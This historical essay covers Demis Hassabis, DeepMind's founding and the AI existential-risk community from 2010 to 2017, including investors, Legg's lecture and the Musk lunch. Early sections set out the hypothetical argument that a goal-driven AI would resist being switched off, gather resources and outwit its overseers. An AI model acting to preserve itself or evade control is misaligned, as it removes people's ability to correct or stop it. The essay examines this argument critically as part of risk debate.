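# Demis Hassabis and the AI safety community, 2010 to 2017

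## DeepMind's founders and the people who feared AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 with Shane Legg, a New Zealander, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from his school days. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the intellectual tasks people can do at least as well as they do. Google bought the company in January 2014. Several people who gave DeepMind money or introductions in its first years thought such a machine could wipe out humanity, and the founders also took the danger seriously. Between 2010 and 2017, this worry reached the company through talks, investors, the contract with Google, a safety board, two conferences and its own research. It is much less clear how much any of this constrained DeepMind.

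Hassabis worked in video games and neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind. He grew up in north London, took up chess at four and by 13 was the second-best player in the world for his age (Hodson, 2019, *DeepMind and Google*). As a teenager he programmed *Theme Park*, a best-selling video game about running an amusement park. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he started his own game studio, Elixir, in 1998. Its most ambitious title, a political simulation, was released in a reduced form to lukewarm reviews, and he closed the studio in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), working on memory and imagination, because he wanted to understand the human brain before trying to build a machine to match it. DeepMind's mission statement followed from the same ambition to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

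### The argument for fear

Around 2010, few people were interested in AI of any kind. Half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain (Metz, Weise et al., 2023, *Ego, fear and money*). A few of those who were interested, here called the risk community, had come to treat AGI as a possible existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They included researchers, writers and donors. The best-known American among them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who wrote mostly online and worked at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, where academics studied threats to human survival, including AI.

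The Singularity Institute also held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which the Silicon Valley billionaire Peter Thiel funded. "Singularity" was the futurists' word for what they expected to follow AGI. Under a hypothesis called the intelligence explosion, a machine as able as its makers could improve its own design, the improved machine could do that work better still, and machine ability would soon far exceed human ability. The result would be superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the audience at the Summits came out of hope rather than dread. Hodson lists talks from 2010 with titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies".

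In the frightening version of the argument, a machine can be dangerous without being malicious. Suppose engineers build a system that can make long plans and give it the goal of keeping a city's electricity running. The system cannot keep the power on if somebody switches it off, and more computers and money would make success more likely. It therefore has a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and it would have much the same reason if it had a different goal. While people are the better planners, they can notice what is happening and switch the system off, but a superintelligent system could foresee the attempt and get around it. Its makers would have to give it the right goals beforehand, and an intelligence explosion would leave them very little time to correct a mistake.

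People have disputed several steps in this argument. A common objection is that evolution gave animals the urge to survive and dominate, but no such process has shaped machines. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), used to find this comforting. In an interview with Mounk (2026), *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he said the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had changed his mind. Hinton told him that an owner who fears a cyberattack on a powerful AI will want the AI to defend itself, because people react too slowly. That would give the AI something like an instinct for self-preservation. Hinton's reply answers part of the objection, but a system that fends off intruders need not fend off its owner unless its designers fail to make it tell the two apart.

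Hinton has also claimed that there are no examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong, gives as counterexamples a parasite that steers the behaviour of mice, a fungus that does the same to ants, and cats that train people to feed them. So intelligence alone does not determine who controls whom. These examples are not very reassuring, though, because the parasites gained control of their hosts through long evolution, and AI developers would have no such series of trials. Hodson made a more basic objection, that the whole picture of the Singularity stood on "untested presumptions". That is fair for the years around 2010, when nobody had a system on which to test any of it and people accepted or rejected the argument on its reasoning alone.

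### Legg's lecture

Of the three founders, Legg has the clearest early record of engaging with these ideas in public. Mallaby told Mounk that Legg and Hassabis met "at a safety lecture", while Hodson has them meeting at UCL. Both could be true. Mallaby did not name the lecture in that interview, but Legg gave one in London at about the right time, on 31 October 2009, and Wood (2009) described it in detail two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. The post does not indicate that Hassabis attended, so it is evidence of what Legg thought shortly before DeepMind existed but does not establish where the two men met.

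Legg spoke at Birkbeck College to about 50 people, at a meeting of UKH+, a group with an interest in how technology might transform human beings. His title was "Machine Super Intelligence". Much of the talk was about evidence that general learning programs were starting to work. One of them, MC-AIXI, had learned noughts and crosses, small mazes and a simple version of Pac-Man although its programmers had not built in the best way to play any of them, and it was moving on to draughts. The last of his 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. It began from three assumptions:

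- Desktop computers would run at petaflop speed, a million billion calculations a second.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate deep belief networks, a kind of layered neural network.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

If so, Legg reasoned, many groups would be building brain-like AGI, and the more promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktop machines. An almost human-level program moved onto such hardware might suddenly become superintelligent, with unpredictable results. By then, he expected, there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Friendly AI was the risk community's name for a method of building AI that would stay safe for humanity however intelligent it became.

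Wood saw two possible responses and liked neither. Researchers could move from AGI to Friendly AI, but they worked independently all over the world and nobody could make them. Or people could tell themselves that AGI would take longer than Legg thought, which struck Wood as reckless. Commenters on his post raised two more disputes that have continued since. One reader, Dirk Bruere, doubted that anyone could work out Friendly AI before understanding AGI, in which case the safety theory might arrive too late. Another thought that cleverer people are generally kinder, and expected a superintelligent machine to see humans as its stupid parents and spare them. A third referred that reader to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which has no reason to spare anything it could turn into more of them. If a machine can be intelligent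 without being kind, we can learn little from human examples, because all human minds share the same evolutionary history.

Bruere's point matters most for what came next, because if safety research has to wait until somebody understands AGI, a person who fears AGI has a reason to build it, carefully, before others do. About a year after the lecture, Legg co-founded a company with that goal. According to Metz and colleagues, the three founders believed that their understanding of the risks made them uniquely placed to protect the world. Suleyman has said that he sees no contradiction in this, because the goal was to "mitigate the downsides" and never to pause the technology. The position is coherent but also convenient, since it gives its holders a reason to start building AGI without specifying when they should stop.

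### Thiel's money and Tallinn's

Hassabis needed investors, and London had almost none for such a project. In August 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco about what neuroscience could contribute to building AGI. Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, since Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited so that he could have a minute with Thiel.

Accounts of how Hassabis pitched Thiel differ in detail but agree in outline. Metz and colleagues write that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Hassabis told them that he had prepared for the meeting for a year, knew that Thiel loved chess, and was delighted to find a chessboard in the living room of Thiel's town house. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis opened at the conference with a remark to Thiel about the balance between the bishop and the knight and didn't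 mention his company. According to Mallaby, Thiel invited him to his house for the next day, and Hassabis pitched the company there.

DeepMind raised £2m in this first round, including £1.4m from Thiel, according to Hodson. Metz and colleagues also give £1.4m, or about $2.25m, but attribute it to Thiel and his venture capital firm together. Mallaby's figure of $2m from Thiel is the same sum rounded. Only Mallaby says that the money bought half the company. He considers the price absurdly low and says Hassabis accepted it because he had no other offer.

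So DeepMind reached its first major investor through the risk community. Neither Hodson nor Metz and colleagues report that the money came with any safety condition, and Thiel was unlikely to ask for one. At the previous year's Summit he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Mallaby said that Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was, and Hassabis would answer that nobody should ask that about the biggest invention in history. According to a LessWrong review of the biography, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. He still did well when Google bought the company, as Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%.

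Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune with Skype. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) describes him as the investor who has arguably done most to address that threat. He later co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. His investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds but not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company, so it is misleading to name him beside Thiel as an original funder, as people sometimes do. He was also a director of DeepMind, according to his profile at LCFI, a Cambridge centre for research on AI. A board seat brings information and a vote that an outside critic lacks, but a 1% stake carries little voting power. Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, also invested, some two years after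 Thiel.

### Three tests of a constraint

The risk community's ideas could have influenced conversation at DeepMind without constraining what the company did. A constraint here means an idea or rule that required DeepMind to give something up, that someone else could enforce, or that changed what the company built, when it built it or for whom.

Sacrifice is the simplest of these to check. A fishmonger who promises to sell only fresh fish shows whether he means it on Saturday night, when he either throws away the unsold fish and loses the money or keeps it on ice for Monday. For a laboratory, the equivalent might be turning down a higher offer or assigning good researchers to safety when it could have used them elsewhere.

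A promise is also stronger if an outsider can enforce it. A tenant can go to court over a boiler repair promised in the lease, but can only hope if the landlord promised it over the telephone. For DeepMind, it matters who held a written promise, whether that person could act on it without the company's consent, and whether the event it covered ever happened. A contract that takes effect only once AGI exists has no force until then.

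The last test, whether the work itself changed, is the hardest to apply. A laboratory may accept the warnings about AGI and change nothing, or it may change its work for other reasons. For example, it may study how to make its systems behave reliably because it fears extinction or because unreliable systems are useless, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. The test therefore requires some evidence of what DeepMind would otherwise have done.

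At the founding, the risk community's worry met none of these tests. Thiel held enough shares to press the company but wanted speed, while Tallinn, who wanted caution, arrived later and held very little of the stock. The founders' ties to Yudkowsky's circle had helped them raise money rather than cost them any, since Yudkowsky made the introduction that led to the first cheque.

### The sources

Much of what the public knows about these years comes from journalists who reconstructed them afterwards. Mallaby had the best access. He spent over thirty hours with Hassabis and also interviewed people with reason to disagree with him, including his estranged co-founder, Suleyman. But Hassabis was recalling events from more than a decade earlier and had a reputation to protect, and Mallaby won his cooperation partly by arguing that a man about to disrupt everybody's lives should explain his motives.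 Mallaby is also openly sympathetic, and described Hassabis to Mounk as "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field". His account is good evidence of what Hassabis now says he intended, but weaker evidence of what Hassabis intended in 2010.

Hodson has nearly the opposite weakness. He spoke to 25 people, but Hassabis refused repeated requests for an interview. Most of the sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge what they stood to gain, and some of his most important claims rely on a single person. But he published in 2019, much closer to the events. Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, some of them on the record, Hassabis included, but they covered the whole industry and DeepMind is only part of their account. All of these writers are less careful with numbers than they appear. Hodson says *Theme Park* sold 15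 million copies, while Mallaby says more than five million. Where they agree independently, as on Thiel's role, they are probably right. Wood's post on Legg's lecture is more valuable than its length suggests, because he wrote it before there was a DeepMind for anyone to defend or accuse.

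## What Hassabis said about the dangers of AGI, and his plan for meeting them

Hassabis's talk at the Singularity Summit on 14 August 2010 was the first public mention of DeepMind. He kept to neuroscience, although the dangers of AGI were a familiar subject at these conferences. Bostrom had given a talk on AI and existential risks at the first Summit in 2006, according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an online index.

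Hodson describes the talk in some detail but reports no remark about danger. Hassabis told the audience that researchers had gone about AGI in the wrong way. Some had tried to write down all the rules a thinking system would need, but he believed the brain was too subtle for that. Others were copying its physical wiring into computers, which he compared to taking a computer apart and examining its transistors to learn how Microsoft Excel works. He wanted to copy the brain's methods instead. For example, recent studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and he thought AI researchers should build systems that did something similar.

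The Kurzweil Library's interview *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), published two days before the talk, is similar. Hassabis said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He thought the missing piece was a way for a machine to get from what it perceives to abstract ideas, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He said AGI was at least 50 years away by whole-brain simulation, a method he rejected, and gave no date for his own approach. He did not mention risk in the interview either.

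Hassabis gave no warning about AGI at the Summit, but this may mean little, since he had come for Thiel's money and a warning would have been an odd way to ask for it. In an undated interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that he and his colleagues had thought about the ethics of AI "from the start of DeepMind and even before". Nothing he said at the Summit confirms this, but Legg's 2009 lecture makes it plausible. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby even said that the lecture "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He described a video in which Legg smiles as he explains that machines may do things people can't control. When somebody in the audience asks for the antidote, Legg repeats the question, almost giggling. Mallaby thinks people laugh at their own annihilation because they find it absurd. DeepMind does seem to have begun with a warning,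 but Legg was the one who gave it in public.

Hassabis is not among the listed speakers for the 2011 Summit, where Yudkowsky spoke on open problems in Friendly AI and Tallinn gave a talk. Hassabis's views on the dangers of AGI are much easier to follow from 2014, when Google's purchase of DeepMind made him newsworthy.

### Interviews and lectures, 2014 to 2017

The change was small at first. Hassabis lectured at UCL on 9 May 2014, and the abstract in UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is about "high profile breakthroughs towards general AI" and doesn't mention any dangers. *MIT Technology Review* profiled him that year, when he was setting up the safety board, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reprinted the relevant passage. He said that he and others at Google needed "to be cognizant of" the possible downsides of advanced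 AI. He laughed that DeepMind, whose best-known programs had learned to play old video games, was "still playing Atari games", then added, "But we are on the first rungs of the ladder."

The magazine's writer took the board as a strong sign that Hassabis expected fast progress. But someone who expected slow progress might also set up a board early to have it ready, and Hassabis's joke about Atari fits that reading better.

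DeepMind's three founders explained their views more fully the following year in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), their answer to the website Edge's annual question, "What do you think about machines that think?" They wrote that they had long been "standing up for the idea" that everyone should think seriously about the safety and ethics of AI. They disagreed with optimists who believed human-level AI was very close, and complained about Hollywood and the doomsday images in the press. They said the remaining technical problems would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power, which would disappoint some people but give researchers time to deal with the safety and ethical questions. The essay does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", and the founders did not say what DeepMind would do if the questions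 were still open after a generation.

Hassabis also lectured to broader audiences in 2015. He gave a talk called "General Learning Algorithms" at the Royal Society on 22 May (video in insideHPC's *Data Science 101*) and a public lecture at the British Museum on 4 November for the Royal Television Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology. RTS's *Will smart machines out-create us?* reports that at the museum he repeated the company's mission of solving intelligence first and then everything else. He also told the audience, "If we have something this powerful we need to think about the ethics." According to Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet*, he then reassured them that human-level machine intelligence was at least a few decades away.

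Meanwhile Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned about AI, which Hawking told the BBC could "end mankind". When the BBC asked Hassabis about such concerns, he accepted that misuse of AI "could do harm", the phrase in the headline of the BBC's *Google's Demis Hassabis*. He defined AI as "the science of making machines smart", and said that smart machines might help society solve all kinds of big problems.

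Hassabis was sharper at a meeting of the Cambridge Society for the Application of Research, which International Business Times covered in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* The talk probably dates from 2016 or 2017, because DeepMind was by then analysing patient data for the Royal Free Hospital in London. Hassabis said he had rebuked people like Musk and Bill Gates. He said they were brilliant in their own fields but were "commenting on something they actually know very little about", and that the press repeated them because they were celebrities. He also said that a "general meme of fearfulness" drives reasoned debate away.

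By this time he had a far bigger audience. In 2016, 280 million people watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion at the board game Go in a five-game match in Seoul. Hodson reports that DeepMind was careful about how it used such attention because it did not want to frighten the public with the prospect of AGI. Researchers complained that they had to get through layers of internal approval before submitting a paper.

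With general audiences, Hassabis mostly talked about ethics, misuse and how far off AGI was, but he did discuss superintelligence in front of specialists. Jesus College's *Machine superintelligence and humanity* describes a one-day meeting at a Cambridge college that he and Tallinn attended some time after the sale to Google, where academics, politicians and business people discussed the move from AI to superintelligence. In January 2017 he also sat on a panel about superintelligence at the Asilomar conference in California.

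### The argument he kept making

Hassabis did not set these remarks out as a formal argument, but the same claims recur. The most basic is that the world needs AGI. The founders' essay refers to "increasingly complex, interdependent and urgent challenges", and he told the *Observer* newspaper that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy and financial systems, among other things. But these benefits may not require AGI. DeepMind's later successes include a program that finds signs of eye disease in scans and another that predicts the shapes of proteins, and neither is close to general. Hassabis could answer that somebody has to build each such program separately, whereas an AGI could take on problems for which nobody has built a tool. That is a real advantage, and delay does harm people, such as patients who die before a cure arrives. But if the risk community is right that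 AGI might end humanity, a slower cure may still be better, and a list of AGI's benefits does not show how likely that outcome is.

Hassabis reassured the public that AGI was far off, saying it would take "a generation", or at least a few more decades. The forecast was reasonable for 2015, and many researchers would have thought it too bold. But his co-founder Legg had previously thought AGI could come sooner. Legg's "Halloween Scenario" of 2009 was about the early 2020s, and Mallaby told Ferriss that Legg expected superintelligence by 2030, only 15 years after the essay that Legg signed. AlphaGo also showed how unreliable such forecasts are, since it won at Go about a decade earlier than experts had expected.

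Hassabis now talks about a much shorter timeline. At an event hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people would look back in ten years and realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now". In August 2026 Google announced that he would hand over day-to-day control of the laboratory to concentrate on the future of AGI, as chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet and chair of Google DeepMind. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Google's leaders were signalling that AGI was within reach. A generation has not yet passed since 2015, so the earlier estimate may still turn out to be right. But it was a mistake to take "a few more decades" as a reason to leave the problem to the next generation.

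He also tended to describe the danger as one of use. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that, as with any powerful technology, the benefits of AI would depend on people applying it with care, and his reply to Musk and Hawking concerned misuse. Misuse is a real problem, but the risk community was mainly worried about machines that are dangerous even when their owners are careful and nobody misuses them, like the one that keeps a city's electricity running. Applying AI with care could include designing it carefully, and the founders did write about safety as well as ethics. But a general reader who heard the word "misuse" would probably picture a criminal or a dictator and conclude that AGI in good hands was safe.

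In their essay, the founders claim that AGI is a long way off, so researchers can work on safety before it arrives. Bruere had already doubted in 2009 that anyone could make AGI safe before understanding how it works. The founders could reply that some of the work can start with existing systems, for example by finding out how a program that learns from rewards goes wrong in a video game. That seems right, but each success at DeepMind also brought AGI nearer and left less time for safety research, which would have to speed up to compensate. Hassabis and his colleagues did not say how much of their effort would go into safety, or who else would do the work.

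Finally, Hassabis argued that alarm from famous outsiders did harm. He had a point about the press, which liked to illustrate articles on AI with killer robots, and a young researcher might well avoid safety work for fear of being associated with them. But the claim that the critics knew little about AI is a weaker objection than it sounds. Knowing how to build a learning program does not make someone an expert on what happens when a machine becomes cleverer than its makers, which nobody had seen. Legg knew a great deal about AI and was worried too. The people who know most about a technology also usually have money and careers tied up in it, which is a reason to listen to outsiders as well.

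### One laboratory, ahead of everyone else

Hassabis was more definite in private. Mallaby's biography, in a passage quoted in *Book review*, describes him imagining "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" who would work only on creating safe superintelligence. One model for this was the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, partly at a hidden site in New Mexico. The other was *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel in which an army trains a gifted boy, Ender Wiggin, on a space station to save humanity from aliens. According to the reviewer, Hassabis identifies strongly with Ender.

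Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario. The summary of his interview on the podcast Hidden Forces describes it as a single, safety-minded laboratory developing AGI on behalf of all humanity. Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", Mallaby writes, but he shared their assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. The secluded centre came up "in conversation periodically", which suggests it was a recurring hope rather than a firm plan.

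Invented dates can illustrate the reasoning behind the plan. Suppose DeepMind would reach AGI in 2040 and its nearest rival in 2041. DeepMind would have at most a year to check its system before the rival caught up, and the rival might not check its own at all. If DeepMind worked faster and reached AGI in 2035, while the rival still got there in 2041, DeepMind would have six years to stop and test what it had built, though the world would get AGI five years earlier. On this view, faster progress is a safety measure, and so is hiring the best researchers before anyone else can.

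This assumes the rival's date does not move. The rival might reach AGI in 2036 if it learns from DeepMind's papers, or if investors see what DeepMind has done and pay for the rival's computers. DeepMind would still have one year for checking, and every safety researcher would have five fewer years to work.

The single-laboratory plan is in tension with the founders' essay, in which slow progress is helpful because it leaves more years before AGI. The plan gives up some of those years to get a longer lead at the end. Whether this is a good trade depends largely on Bruere's question. If safety researchers can do little until they have a nearly finished AGI, one extra year with it may be worth ten years beforehand. But if they can do a lot with today's systems, as the founders implied in public, rushing ahead loses years of useful work.

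The plan would also have required almost no sacrifice from DeepMind until the end. Any ambitious laboratory hires brilliant people, raises money and tries to get ahead of competitors, whether or not it worries about existential risk. The sacrifice would come when the scientists withdrew to their secluded centre and held back a finished system while others gained on them. By then they would have had the most valuable technology in the world, and the plan as Mallaby describes it gave nobody outside the laboratory the power to make them wait. This does not show that Hassabis was insincere, but an outsider watching DeepMind in 2013 or 2016 could not have told whether he believed in the plan or simply wanted to win.

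### Whether the plan starts the race it fears

DeepMind could not carry out such a plan alone, because it needed other capable people not to compete, and the argument for the plan gave them no reason to stay out. Anyone who believed that a careful laboratory should be the first to build AGI, and that he was more careful than Hassabis, would conclude that he should start his own laboratory, and two people who reasoned this way would end up racing each other.

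Something close to this happened in 2015. Mallaby told Mounk that the early discussions between Musk and Sam Altman about founding OpenAI, a rival laboratory, were all about being safer than DeepMind, which Musk had already tried and failed to buy. In the biography, Mallaby writes that believers in a single laboratory saw the founding of OpenAI as "the Fall". Hassabis was angry because he had let Musk hear DeepMind's plans at a safety board meeting and felt that Musk had used them against him.

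The usual reply is that a race would have come anyway. According to *Book review*, Mallaby leans towards this view, which fits Legg's 2009 prediction that many groups would be building AGI at once. If Legg was right, a careful laboratory that stayed out would only have left the field to careless ones. Another version of the reply is that American companies could hardly have slowed down while the United States was racing China.

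The reviewer is unconvinced by the point about China and uncertain whether it is Mallaby's own view or Hassabis's. The reviewer notes that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have signed treaties on nuclear weapons, and that, according to most of Mallaby's own evidence, Musk and Altman set off the race for reasons unrelated to China. The main nuclear treaties came after several countries already had the bomb, so they are much stronger evidence that rivals can limit a race than that they can prevent one. But the reviewer is surely right about Musk and Altman, whose statements in 2015 were about DeepMind and Google.

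The race was probably coming in some form, but DeepMind seems to have brought it forward by publicising the idea that AGI might be possible. The founders' essay opens by saying that they had been "making the case" for years that AI was progressing rapidly, and it credits a string of successes with improving the climate for ambitious research. A laboratory that wanted nobody else to join in would have no reason to do this unless it needed recruits, a good reputation and the goodwill of a parent company. Hodson describes favourable publicity as one of DeepMind's main sources of leverage over Google.

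Another objection would apply even if no rival had appeared. Hodson asks who should be in charge of AGI if humans can control it. A secluded team would decide that for everyone without asking them. The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable model here. A government ran it and could give its scientists orders, and its original purpose was to get the bomb before Germany. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project still tested a bomb that July. People who have spent years trying to get ahead of a rival may not stop when the reason for hurrying is gone.

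Any remaining hope for a single laboratory ended in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to the Hidden Forces summary. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. At Stanford in 2026 he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up with them. This is nearly the opposite of the old plan, because it relies on an authority outside the laboratories to restrain all of them.

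### Public and private language

Hassabis's public view that AGI was decades away is compatible with his private ideas about what a small group should do in the final years. His public and private statements are harder to reconcile on who would deal with the danger. In the Edge essay, "this community", meaning AI researchers in general, would have a generation to work on the safety questions. In private, he described a handful of people in a hidden centre who would reach AGI first. None of the public remarks quoted above includes this plan, though other people needed to know about it to argue with it or agree to stay out of the race.

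There are innocent reasons for the difference. In 2014 a chief executive who talked about a secret base for building superintelligence would have sounded like a crank and encouraged the kind of headlines Hassabis complained about. But DeepMind also had an interest in the public staying calm, and Hassabis did not take the same calm tone with everyone. In Cambridge he dismissed Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, as one of the celebrities who knew very little about AI. Yet Hassabis had been one of the first people to tell Musk, in private, that AI could be a threat to humanity.

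## The warning to Elon Musk

Hassabis warned Musk about advanced AI in 2012, over lunch in the SpaceX canteen. They had met at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund, which had also put money into SpaceX, and Hassabis secured a tour of the company's rocket factory. At lunch after the tour, Musk explained that he was building rockets so that people could settle Mars and survive there if something went badly wrong on Earth. They also discussed whether machines more intelligent than people might turn on humanity. Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

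The published accounts agree on roughly that much, but they differ on which man raised the danger. Musk later became one of the loudest advocates of the risk community's central fear. Depending on the account, he either got that fear from DeepMind's founder or was already worried when they spoke.

### Four accounts of one lunch

The columnist Maureen Dowd published the earliest of these accounts in *Vanity Fair* in 2017. In her telling, Musk described settling other planets as the most important project in the world, and Hassabis replied that his own project, building superintelligence, was more important. Musk countered that this was one reason to go to Mars. According to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over*, a summary of her article, he wanted a "bolt-hole" in case AI went rogue. Hassabis, amused, said the AI would follow people there.

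The biographer Walter Isaacson (2023) gives a different account in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. He writes that Musk listed world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as disasters that Mars might guard against. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk then said nothing for almost a minute. Metz and colleagues, writing three months later, report Hassabis saying that the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. They write that Musk was speechless because he hadn't thought of that.

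Musk's lawyers gave a fourth version in *Musk v. Altman* (2024), the complaint that began his lawsuit against OpenAI. They wrote that Musk and Hassabis had discussed the greatest threats to society and that Hassabis had emphasised the dangers of AI.

| Account | Who raises the danger | What Hassabis says | Musk's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowd, 2017 | Musk | AI would follow people to Mars | Already counts AI as a reason to go |
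| Isaacson, 2023 | Hassabis | AI belongs on the list of threats | Silent for almost a minute |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | Hassabis | Mars is safe only if the machines don't follow | Speechless |
| *Musk v. Altman*, 2024 | Hassabis | AI is a danger to society | Not described |

Three of the four versions say Hassabis gave the warning, but they are not independent, since the lawyers filed their complaint about five months after Isaacson's book came out and could have relied on it. Dowd wrote closest to the event, which counts in her favour, but Musk was by then campaigning publicly against AI, and her version makes him look far-sighted. The later versions make him look as if he had missed something obvious. Isaacson describes what Musk was thinking during the silence, which he can only have learned from Musk, directly or at second hand. People seldom invent stories in which somebody else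 had the important idea, so Hassabis probably did raise the danger first.

Isaacson quotes Hassabis only briefly, as saying that he and Musk "hit it off right away" and that he went to visit the factory, and tells the rest of the story in his own words. Metz and colleagues quote Hassabis on Thiel's chessboard but not on this exchange. The writers are also not reliable on the details of such conversations. Isaacson dates a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, date it to his party in July 2015.

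The versions may also be closer than they look. Over a long lunch, Musk could have talked about Mars, fallen silent when Hassabis mentioned AI, and then decided that AI was another reason to go to Mars. Someone retelling this five years later might easily leave out the silence. But nobody has produced a note or email from 2012 that would settle the order, and the lawsuit seems unlikely to turn one up. The first item in The Verge's (2026) running list of trial exhibits is an exchange between Musk and Sam Altman from June 2015.

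In every version, though, Hassabis treats the danger as real. He doesn't tell Musk, as he would tell public audiences a few years later, that AGI is decades away or that the risk lies in misuse.

### Warning, boast or pitch

Hassabis could have meant the remark as a sincere warning. Legg had been giving the same warning in public since 2009, and all three founders had links to Yudkowsky's circle, so the idea was familiar at DeepMind well before the company had any reason to impress Musk. The founders also asked for safety terms when they later sold the company, which would have been strange if Hassabis had invented the worry for a lunch.

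In the four versions of the warning, Hassabis never asks Musk to do anything about the danger or suggests a remedy, such as safety research, regulation or slower work at DeepMind. Perhaps he did not because he thought DeepMind was the remedy. Under the single-laboratory plan, a rich man could help by funding the laboratory.

The evidence that Hassabis was boasting comes almost entirely from the opening exchange in Dowd's account, which no other version includes. In her version, the two men are comparing projects, and Hassabis wins because his could follow Musk's to another planet. This was a grand claim for a small company that would become known for teaching a program to play old Atari games. But warning about AGI always flattered the people building it, since a machine has to be extraordinarily powerful to be that dangerous. Someone who sincerely believed the warning would sound boastful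 whatever his motives.

The case that Hassabis was pitching to Musk is stronger. He had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and had used chess to get his attention. Metz and colleagues write that, having won over Thiel, he "worked his way into Mr. Musk's orbit". DeepMind also needed money. According to *Book review*, funding constraints gradually became uncomfortable after 2010, and Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012. Gizmodo, retelling the newspaper's story, states that Hassabis was seeking Musk's investment when he made the remark. This is Gizmodo's inference, since Metz and colleagues do not say so and no account has Hassabis asking for money at the lunch. Still, the conference, the tour and the investment follow the same pattern as the approach to Thiel.

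Musk was already spending a fortune on rockets, partly to guard against human extinction. A warning that Hassabis's own product might exterminate humanity would put off most investors, but it would interest Musk more than a revenue forecast, much as the bishop and the knight had interested Thiel. Hassabis may have chosen the subject for its effect and also believed every word. That seems to me the most likely reading, and if it is right, we can infer little from his sincerity about what he would have been willing to give up to act on the warning.

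### Musk's five million dollars

Isaacson says that Musk invested $5 million soon after the lunch, more than twice what Thiel and his firm had put in during the first round. No account gives an exact date, but they largely agree on his reason. Isaacson says he wanted to monitor what DeepMind was doing, Metz and colleagues say he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology, and Dowd says he was keeping a "wary eye" on it and was not trying to make a fortune. All three explanations appeared after he had fallen out with the company, and they suit someone who wanted to be remembered for keeping watch over AI. But Musk also broke his own informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run, which suggests that this was not an ordinary investment.

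Musk's investment worked badly as a way of watching DeepMind. A minority shareholder can ask questions and may hear plans early, but he can't stop the work, and his access ends when somebody buys the whole company. None of the accounts mentions a safety condition attached to the money. Musk made a profit when Google bought DeepMind, but he no longer had a stake in the company.

Musk may even have helped bring Google to DeepMind. According to Isaacson, Musk described the company to Page a few weeks after the lunch, and *Book review* says that he bragged about his investment. Metz and colleagues instead attribute Google's interest to a demonstration of the Atari program that Page saw. Both could have played a part. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were trying to acquire the laboratory by the end of 2012, which fits the timing of Musk's conversation with Page. But Google was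 looking for AI researchers everywhere that year and would probably have found DeepMind without Musk.

### The attempt to buy DeepMind

Musk was dismayed to hear at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. Isaacson writes that during a party in Los Angeles they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Fortune (2023), summarising Isaacson's book, places this appeal shortly after Musk's quarrel with Page at the 2013 birthday party, while Mallaby dates the bid to early 2014. Google announced the purchase that January, so by Mallaby's dating Musk had at most a few weeks to stop it.

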